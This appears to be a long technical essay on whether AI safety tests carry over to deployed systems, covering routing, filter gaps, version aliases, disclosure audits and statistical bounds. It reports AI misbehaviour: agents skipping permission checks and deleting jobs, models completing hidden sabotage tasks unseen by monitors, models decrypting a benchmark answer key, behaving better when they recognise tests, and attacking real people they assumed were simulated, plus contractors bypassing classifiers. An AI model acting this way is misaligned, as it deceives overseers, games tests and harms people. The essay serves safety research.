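The same weights can also run inside different systems. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, but OpenAI's API doesn't have that filter. Someone who tests a GPT-5 model on Azure could therefore see fewer harmful outputs than customers of OpenAI's API would.

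Routing can change the failure probability without any change to a snapshot. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier sends simple questions to a small AI model and hard ones to a large one. If w is the share of questions that the small model answers, the overall failure probability is

p = w × p_small + (1 − w) × p_large

Suppose a dangerous dose appears in one in 5,000 of the small model's answers and one in 50,000 of the large model's. If 40% of questions go to the small model, the overall rate is one in 10,900 and the pharmacy's claim holds. If the supplier raises that share to 60% to save money, the rate becomes one in 7,800 and the claim fails. The pharmacy would have no direct way to notice the change, because none of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses in its API's responses how a request was routed.

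Tools and permissions can differ from the approved set-up by accident. thezvi describes an Anthropic employee, whose AI use was not monitored, giving an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents. Old instructions made the new agents skip permission checks, and they also ran unmonitored, on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The company noticed when an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake. A safety case that relied on monitoring and permission checks would not have covered those agents.

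### Eleven months without a filter

The best-documented mismatch of this kind also occurred at Anthropic. The company uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and first released models with them in May 2025. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers and converse with it. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

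About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could chat freely, not just rate prepared answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks would not have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have found work as a red-teamer at a vendor.

A label meant for internal traffic caused the gap. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the gap left no record where reviewers would normally look. Finding the problem required checking which traffic reached the classifiers. Testing them more thoroughly would not have revealed it, because they were not running on this traffic.

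Anthropic later used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

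This is reassuring, though the reassurance depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that similar undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

The gap existed in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk as very low. The company now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised the February rating to low. The revision is appropriate even though nobody found any harm, because the original argument relied on a filter that a large group of users didn't have.

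If 1% of traffic bypasses a filter, the failure probability averaged over all users may rise only a little, but an attacker can look for the unprotected route and send every request through it. The safety case therefore has to cover each route separately.

In a second incident involving the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use AI models that their work didn't require. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

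### Names that move to newer snapshots

Many AI models have an *alias*, a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. Anthropic tells customers in its documentation that its aliases change over time, and Google says that its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

DeepSeek has released many versions of its AI under one name. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in the 19 months after May 2024. At that pace, the pharmacy's six-month claim would span about three releases. In one update, DeepSeek pointed both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder at its new V2.5 model. A company that had tested the earlier models separately then got V2.5 under both names, a different model from either one it had tested.

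Customers can avoid this if the provider offers a fixed name for each snapshot, but the name works only while the provider keeps that snapshot available. The withdrawal date can depend on the host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Even with a fixed name for the weights, the system prompt or the filters may change.

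### Learning during use

The changes described so far happen because someone at a company makes a decision or a mistake. Under *continual learning*, the weights would change as people use the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this would be a problem for safety tests. Developers currently freeze a model's weights before testing it, and conversations after release don't change them. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is looking it up in stored text, which is easy to delete. If the model had learned something harmful and stored it in its weights, nobody would know how to remove it reliably.

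The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates itself whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. When the assistant refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that complying usually satisfies users, so it starts to refuse less often. It may also learn about attacks from legitimate security researchers. In both cases, test results from six months earlier no longer describe the assistant, although nobody attacked it or decided to update it. Safety training is especially vulnerable because it is stored in the same weights that the new learning changes.

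These are thought experiments, and the Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier AI models. The research agent in Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch also keeps changing after release, but its developer controls the training. If an assistant learned from its users' approval, its developer would not control the training unless the developer added a way to do so.

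### Reporting which version was tested

A reader of a safety case can only ask whether a change matters if the developer has said what it tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Three of its questions concern the version:

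- Which exact version or versions of the AI model did the developer test?
- Which safety measures were active during the test, and how did the developer adapt its methods to them?
- What techniques did the developer use to draw out the AI model's full abilities?

The second question matters because a low score can mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who publishes only the scores with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. They also want developers to report results under alternative test conditions. For example, if a developer ran the same test with and without safeguards, readers could see how much of a low score came from refusals.

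Some of these details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body. The standard covers how well a developer reports its tests, but a clear report can still describe a bad test. Outsiders also can't always repeat the test, because developers sometimes test model versions that they never release.

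### What outsiders can check

Even a perfect answer to STREAM's first question is only a statement by the developer. To check it, an outsider needs a *chain of custody*, a checkable record that links the tested system to the one people are using. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such a record at nine developers that sell access to their own AI models and at seven hosts, companies or services that run AI models for customers.

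The paper checks the developers' public documents and APIs against 29 questions. Where it reports a total for a question, the figure in brackets in the table is the number of developers that met the condition.

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Versions | Do names include a version or date (9 of 9)? Can a customer fix an exact version (5 of 9)? Do documents say which version an alias points to (2 of 9)? Does the API return a version identifier? |
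| Change records | Is there a changelog (8 of 9)? Does it describe changes in behaviour (3 or 4 of 9; the paper gives both)? Does it disclose changes relevant to safety (2 of 9)? Can a program read it (2 of 9)? Do developers using the API get notice of changes? |
| Chatbot and API | Does the provider say which API version its chatbot uses (0 of 7)? Does the changelog cover the chatbot (1 of 7)? |
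| Retirement | Is there a written policy? How much notice do customers get for standard AI models, and for previews? Do old and new versions overlap? Does the provider define its terms? How long does support last on average? |
| Safety tests | Does the report name the exact version tested (1 of 9)? Can an outsider match the served version to a published test (0 of 9)? Does the developer repeat tests after updates (6 of 9)? Does it describe safety differences between versions (6 of 9) and between sizes (6 of 9)? Does the usage policy apply to specific versions (0 of 9)? Are there numerical safety results (7 of 9)? |
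| Repeatability | Can a user switch off randomness? Can a user set the random seed? What information comes with each response? |
| Monitoring | Can a program list the available AI models? Do the terms allow benchmarking and publication (3 of 9)? |

Most questions were worth one point, and a few were worth more. The maximum score was 37, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which had no comparable chatbot to assess.

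| Developer | Points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The hosting services were judged on four criteria: whether they show the underlying model version, disclose details such as numerical precision, provide identifiers that never change, and keep records of past deployments. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model.

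The row on safety tests is more informative than the totals. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but no outsider can confirm that those results belong to the deployed system. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't identify which of the dated snapshots offered in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. Only Anthropic got the point for naming a tested snapshot, and it only partly met the condition because some of its scores come from other snapshots. Even with a named snapshot, outsiders have to trust that the deployed weights, system prompt and classifiers match those tested.

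An outsider could instead repeat the tests on the served system, but six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage in the table, prohibits using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes".

The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly changes its AI models. One person did the scoring, but a co-author checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall also searched for counterexamples wherever every developer had scored zero, which makes the central finding more reliable than small differences in the ranking.

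A second audit reached the same conclusion. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined seven developers and six hosts and found that none met its full standard. The standard required a provider's public documents to identify the tested version, show which version the API was serving, and explain when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests or narrow the earlier safety claims.

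The paper also reports four small experiments on deployed systems. One examined replies that steer a user away from harm without refusing, which a test that only counts refusals would misread. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated requests over 30 days with randomness switched off. The experiments showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving set-up, the language and time, but they could not identify the causes. Unless a deployed system is publicly linked to a tested version, outsiders cannot tell a new snapshot from a new filter or a different numerical precision.

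Replicate already labels each deployment with a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the deployed files, and keeps old versions available. Changing any file changes the hash, so a tester who records the hash can later request exactly the same version. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. A similar hash for a closed system would have to cover its system prompt, filters and routing rules as well as its weights, but the developer could publish the hash without revealing any of them.

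## Carrying test results over to a new version

A developer whose deployed version differs from the tested one can run every test again, and some engineering standards require it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the earlier version's record is still some evidence about the new one, though it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

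There are several ways to decide, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Approach | Main assumption | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare capabilities | the harm requires an ability that the tests would reveal | benchmarks on the new version |
| Bound the change mathematically | the probabilities of the answers moved by no more than a stated amount | calculations with both sets of weights |
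| Allow for past changes | this change resembles earlier ones | failure rates for several earlier versions |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | the new version is no worse, with a stated probability | a justification for that probability, and some new tests |
| Retest in pairs | the test requests resemble real ones | the same requests sent to both versions |

### Arguing from capability

In a *relative capability assessment*, a developer runs the same benchmarks on a new AI model and on one it has already judged safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes two ways this comparison can support a release. The new model may score consistently lower than a model that was safe without safeguards, or it may score about the same as a model that needed safeguards and be released with the same ones. The benchmarks are mostly automated,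 so the comparison takes only days.

Benchmark scores are only indirectly related to real harm. A new model that can operate a computer might be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it scores lower on biology questions.

The argument also works only for harms that require a capable model. A less capable model is less likely to help someone build a weapon, but it may well make more mistakes about paracetamol. So the pharmacy chain can't defend its claim by showing that the new version is no more capable than the old one.

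If the new model scores higher than the old one, the developer can argue that it is still far from dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum considers this reasonable when even a large measurement error would not put the model near the threshold of concern. When the model is closer to the threshold, a small benchmark gain may be a meaningful step towards a dangerous ability.

Google builds this margin into the alert thresholds it sets below its critical capability levels. Suppose the critical level is eight solved challenges out of ten, and no model has gained more than three between rounds of testing. An alert threshold of five then leaves enough room, because a model that solves four should have no successor that solves more than seven before the next round. But if progress speeds up and the next model gains five, it will pass the critical level before it is tested. The margin therefore depends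 on a forecast of progress as well as on the test.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives some weight to comparisons with earlier models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers may have to publish a summary of a model's safety report unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

### A report that covers later models

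Anthropic (2025) wrote the conditions for such an extension into its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report concludes that Claude Opus 4 poses a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe. It also covers some later models, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes. For each assumption behind the conclusion, Anthropic gives an example of something that would cast doubt on it unless further investigation settled the matter. They include:

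| Assumption | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model for misalignment | wide use of a newly fine-tuned model |
| The tests can detect abilities, such as deception, that would undermine the audit | a model with less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test |
| The model has no new abilities that would defeat the audit | a gain in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
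| The model is as capable as its training would suggest | abilities on risky tasks that peak early in fine-tuning and then decline without explanation |
| Progress is gradual | five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous covered model, or an equivalent jump in pretraining |
| People can see how the model behaves | use in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |

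Anthropic exempts small patches from the audit if they use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and Anthropic doesn't expect them to change the model's alignment. The second condition matters more because, according to the report, even small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment. Since the exemption relies on what Anthropic expects, it would not catch a surprise like the faulty dataset that taught a Claude snapshot to misbehave.

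The halving rule can allow a large increase in a model's success rate on sabotage tests before its condition is met. One of these tests, SHADE-Arena, gives an AI model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, while another AI model watches for suspicious behaviour. With a hidden place to write notes, Opus 4 completed the side task undetected 26% of the time and failed the other 74%. To meet the condition, a new model would have to fail less than 37% of the time, and so succeed more than 63% of the time. Some of the other conditions would probably be met before then.

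After a lighter audit that included SHADE-Arena, Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 stayed within the scope. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside it because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models showed more evaluation awareness than Opus 4. Comparing capabilities alone would have missed the increase in evaluation awareness, which makes the tests less trustworthy.

"More capable" isn't always well defined. Opus 4 did better on SHADE-Arena than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, when the models had hidden notes (26% against 16%) and when they had neither notes nor extended thinking (17% against 11%). But when the monitor could read their extended thinking, Opus 4 never succeeded, while Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time. Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning, despite instructions not to.

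Anthropic later committed to writing a new sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments".

### Bounding how far the answers moved

Some developers are trying to test a snapshot from late in training and then use automatic measurements to check that later changes stay within bounds. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described these techniques as not yet reliable. One reason is that most measures of how much a model has changed provide little information about rare failures.

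Suppose both versions receive requests drawn from the same source. Let P(x) be the probability that the old version gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the new version does. Their failure probabilities, p and q, are the sums of P(x) and Q(x) over all harmful answers. The developer has a bound on p and wants one on q.

A common measure of change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of answers. The harmful answers are one such set, so

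q ≤ p + TV

Developers often measure something else, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is the average, over the new version's answers, of ln(Q(x)/P(x)), and its unit is the nat. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts it:

TV ≤ √(divergence / 2)

As with compression, a shift too small to notice among ordinary answers can multiply a rare failure. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a total variation distance of up to √0.01, or 0.1. If the old version fails once in 10,000 uses, this bound allows the new one to fail up to 10.01% of the time. A tighter calculation from the same divergence lowers that limit to about 0.6%, which is still roughly 60 times the old rate.

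A limit on the ratio Q(x)/P(x) does carry over. If no answer is more than twice as likely as before, then adding up the harmful answers gives at most twice the old total:

if Q(x) ≤ 2P(x) for every x, then q ≤ 2p

The pharmacy's upper bound is one in 13,350 and its claim is one in 10,000, so the claim still holds if the ratio is at most 1.33.

Some changes guarantee a limit on how much more likely any answer can become. If the new system draws two answers from the old AI model and shows the customer whichever looks better, no answer can become more than twice as likely as before, however badly the system chooses. The same limit applies to a filter that discards answers and draws new ones, provided it passes at least half of the old model's answers to every request.

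Retraining offers no such guarantee, and small changes accumulate over a long answer. If each token in a 300-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20 times as likely. To guarantee that the whole answer becomes at most twice as likely, the developer would have to limit the increase to 0.23% per token.

*Rényi divergences* fall between these extremes. They have an order, and higher orders give more weight to answers whose probability rose the most. For order 2,

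D₂ = ln Σ Q(x)²/P(x), and q ≤ √(p × e^D₂)

If the divergence D₂ is 0.1 and the old rate p is one in 10,000, the new rate is at most √(0.0001 × 1.105), or about 1%. The formula p + √(p(1 − p)(e^D₂ − 1)) gives a tighter bound of 0.33% from the same information. For a divergence D of general order a, the simple bound becomes (p × e^D)^((a − 1)/a), which approaches the likelihood-ratio bound as a grows.

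| Limit on the change | Largest new failure rate, if the old rate was 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.1 | 1,001 in 10,000 |
| Rényi divergence of 0.1, order 2 (simple bound) | 105 in 10,000 |
| Rényi divergence of 0.1, order 10 (simple bound) | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 2 in 10,000 |

The limits that give the most protection are also the hardest to establish. Suppose retraining raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to one in 1,000 and changes almost nothing else. The divergence of order 2 is then 0.69. A developer who estimates it from 500 of the new version's answers has a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answer and concluding that the divergence is about zero. Because a sample can easily miss rare answers, using one to bound a change in their probability is hard for the same reason as using one to bound the failure rate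 directly.

### Learning from earlier updates

A developer with a long record can look at how much the failure rate moved when it released earlier versions. For each update, it divides the new failure rate by the old one and takes the logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving count as equal changes in opposite directions. It then calculates the standard deviation, s, of these logarithms. If they follow a bell curve centred on zero, the next change has a 95% chance of staying below the factor

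e^(1.645 × s)

If a typical update doubles or halves the rate, s is ln 2 (about 0.69) and the factor is about 3.1. The pharmacy would have to raise its bound from one in 13,350 to about one in 4,300, and its claim would fail. To support the claim with this allowance, it would have needed about 94,000 clean answers from the old version instead of 40,000.

That calculation assumes the developer knows the spread exactly. With k past updates, a safer factor is e^(t × s × √(1 + 1/k)), where t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for small samples. With the same measured spread, this factor is about 5 after five updates and about 10 after three.

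Measurement noise, by contrast, inflates the factor. If each version produced only ten failures in testing, chance would give the logarithms a standard deviation of about 0.45 even if nothing had changed. Subtracting the variance due to noise from the measured variance lowers the standard deviation from 0.69 to 0.53 and the factor from 3.1 to 2.4.

Very rare failures usually don't appear in testing of any version, so developers have no record of how much the rates of these failures vary between versions. They have to estimate that variation from more common failures and assume that the rates of rare ones change by similar factors. The SHADE-Arena results cast some doubt on this assumption. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, the success rate rose by factors of 1.6 and 1.5 in two settings and fell to zero in the third, so a developer who had looked at only one setting would have misjudged the change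 in at least one other.

The past updates must also be the same kind of change as the new one. A record of small patches gives little guidance about a new training run. If the developer tested every earlier release and fixed the ones that failed, the record would show only the changes that passed, so it would understate the risk of releasing an update without those tests.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

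*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, instead of the complete prior that ordinary Bayesian inference requires. It considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to replacements such as a new emergency shutdown system for a reactor.

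In their basic case, the assessor states two beliefs:

- The old system's failure probability is at most p_A, with probability 1 − α.
- The new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's, with probability c.

In one example, p_A is 0.001, α is 0.01 and c is 0.9. The chance that both statements are true is then at least c − α, or 89%, and if they are, the new system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Nothing the assessor has said rules out a new system that fails every time in the other 11% of cases. The worst possible average is therefore

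S = (c − α) × p_A + (1 − c + α) × 1 = 0.00089 + 0.11 = 11.1%

The assessor is 99% sure that the old system is good and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, but still has to allow for failure on about 11% of uses. Even certainty that the new system is no worse would reduce this only to 1.1%, because the 1% doubt about the old system would remain.

A few tests of the new system help a great deal, since a system that always fails would not pass even one. After n clean tests, the worst case puts the doubtful 11% on a single failure probability z, high enough to do damage but low enough to have a fair chance of passing. Writing w for 1 − c + α, the theorem gives the worst average as the largest value, over all z above p_A, of

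[(1 − w) p_A (1 − p_A)^n + w z (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − w)(1 − p_A)^n + w (1 − z)^n]

The table compares the results with those of an analyst who ignores the old system and treats every failure probability as equally likely.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case average, using the old system | Average with equal prior weights, ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
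| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.0998% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

After ten clean tests of the new system, the old system's record helps a lot. After 1,000 it makes almost no difference, and after 10,000 the conservative estimate of the new system's failure probability is ten times higher than the estimate that ignores the record. The conservative estimate can't fall below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor said only that the old system's failure probability was at most 0.001 and the new one's was no higher, so in the worst case both are exactly 0.001.

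For the pharmacy chain, suppose an assessor treats the old bound of one in 13,350 as a 95% belief and is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Without new tests, the worst-case average rate is 15%. About 2,400 clean answers from the new version bring it below one in 10,000. That is far fewer than the 30,000 needed for a 95% upper bound of one in 10,000, but the result is weaker because an average below one in 10,000 can still leave a substantial chance that the true rate is higher.

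#### How to get more credit

The floor disappears if the assessor can assign some probability to the old system never failing. If that probability is 50% and the other numbers are unchanged, 10,000 tests without a failure reduce the worst case to 0.0037%. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it is very hard to defend for an AI model that chooses its words at random, because such a model gives almost any sequence of words some probability, however small.

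The assessor could instead give a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues tried one with an average of about 1 in 1,000. If the new system was certain to be no worse than the old one, 100,000 clean tests gave a worst-case average of 0.26 in 10,000. The standard method, which ignores the old system, would need 175,000 clean tests to put a 99% bound at that level. With 90% confidence that the new system was no worse (c = 0.9), the same 100,000 tests gave only 1.14 in 10,000, which the standard method reaches with about 40,400. The comparison isn't exact, since one figure is an average and the other a bound, but it suggests that a 10% doubt can more than cancel the benefit of using the old system's record.

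They also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, which might seem cautious to an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse. With the distribution above, 100,000 clean tests would then give an average failure probability of about 0.09 in 10,000, a third of the worst case. This prior leaves out the possibility that the new system is better only where the old one would have been terrible, and that its failure probability there is still mediocre and takes many tests to expose.

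The assessor has to justify c. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, because fixes succeed more often than they make things worse. In the basic case, with c at 0.5, 1,000 clean tests give a worst case of 0.13%, not much above the 0.104% for c at 0.9. Salako and colleagues think adding an independent safety monitor justifies much more confidence, since the new system should fail only where the old one would have. Adding an output filter to an unchanged snapshot is a change of this kind, but retraining isn't, because the developer can't list everything it altered.

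Salako and colleagues also replaced the worst-case average with a confidence bound, and applied the method to changes in surroundings. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants 95% confidence that it will cause less than one fatal accident per 100 million miles in another. The company starts out 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times better than that. Without using evidence from the first city, it needs to drive 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal accident.

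A small amount of driving in the first city didn't reduce the driving needed in the second. Between 10 million and a billion miles usually did, sometimes to zero. But with far more than a billion miles, the requirement rose again. The assessor's stated beliefs allowed for a car that was superb in the first city but just short of adequate in the second, and a superb record in the first made that combination more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject this as absurd, and take such results as a sign that the assessor has relevant knowledge they haven't yet stated. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without a failure.

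### Retesting in pairs

The most direct way to find out what an update changed is to send the same requests to both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends such paired comparisons for AI models, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note.

Suppose a tester sends the same 2,000 requests to each version. Both versions fail on 30, only the old one fails on another 5, and only the new one fails on another 17. The 30 shared failures don't help compare the versions, so the tester looks at the other 22. If the versions were equally safe, each of these failures would be equally likely to come from either version, and 17 or more would come from the new one only 0.8% of the time. A tester who compared only the totals, 35 failures and 47, would calculate that a gap this large arises by chance about 9% of the time.

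The number of requests needed depends on how often both versions fail on the same request. The table shows how many requests must be sent to each version for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Failure rate doubles from | If the new version fails wherever the old one did | If the two versions' failures are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 670 | 1,830 |
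| 0.1% | 6,700 | 18,500 |
| 0.01% | 67,000 | 185,000 |

Pairing reduces the work by almost two thirds at best. It is still a poor choice for rare failures, because about 30,000 answers without a failure from the new version alone would show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A paired test that finds no significant difference also doesn't prove that nothing changed. If the pharmacy compared 2,000 pairs and saw no new failures, requests that fail only on the new version could still make up 0.15% of the total, which is 15 times the pharmacy's limit.

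Pairs are much more useful when the tester can measure something finer than pass or fail. A developer with both sets of weights can calculate the elicitation probability of a harmful answer to each request and compare its logarithm between versions. If the change in this logarithm varies between requests with a standard deviation of 2, about 52 requests would be enough to detect, with the same reliability, an average rise of ln 2, meaning that the harmful answers typically became twice as likely. The developer also needs to look at the largest increases, because the average can stay level while one request becomes far more dangerous.

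Answers vary between attempts even when nothing has changed, so the tester should run the old version twice to measure how often its answers differ. A customer such as the pharmacy has to do this before the provider withdraws the old snapshot.

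## Testing under conditions that resemble real use

Even if a developer serves exactly the snapshot it tested, the results can mislead, because the test conditions differ from those of real use.

### Why the same snapshot behaves differently

Testers mostly write requests that they expect to cause trouble, or collect ones that caused it before. This works well for finding out whether a failure is possible, but poorly for estimating how often it will happen. If half the questions in a test mention an overdose and only one customer in a thousand does, the failure rate in the test is not a good estimate of the rate on the pharmacy's website. Wording also affects results. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether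 the user phrased the prompt as a question.

An agent under test usually works in a tidy copy of a computer system. In a real system, files go missing, connections drop and web search results change from day to day. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that unexpected tool failures often lead AI models to misbehave, so a test in which every tool works may miss the most important situations.

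Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark, found the answer key and decrypted it, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). On those questions, its score did not measure how well it could do research for a user.

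### How often AI models notice, and what they do about it

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read an AI model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this "verbalized" awareness and expects more capable models to be better at concealing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

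Researchers can also look in an AI model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic found such signs on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations.

An AI model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a safety case only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal signs linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly says whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of test awareness.

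*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. The models were given a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single task, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the nearly fivefold drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

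AI models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six AI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did change the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An agent can therefore fail a test partly because it has misjudged what the testers want.

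An AI model's belief that nothing is real can also be dangerous. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

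Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it recognises the test. AISI wrote that it couldn't rule this out for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. One remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had AI models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and produced transcripts that the models could not reliably distinguish from real coding work.

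### Restricting the claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that developers should restrict their safety claims when behaviour depends on the test context. They define the *Evaluation Differential* for one kind of behaviour as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often the behaviour occurs under test-like conditions and P_D how often it occurs under conditions like those of real use. In their example, an AI model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim allows at most 10% in deployment. If other evidence suggests that ED is about −20 percentage points, because the AI model restrains itself when it recognises a test, the deployment rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The test seems to support the claim, but the claim is false.

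They sort claims into four types:

| Type | When it applies | What the developer may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | the claim is only that the AI model can do something, or the test is harsher than real use and gives an upper bound | the original claim, for the stated conditions |
| Degraded | the claim gives a rate in deployment, and behaviour differs between tests and use | a range or a limit in one direction |
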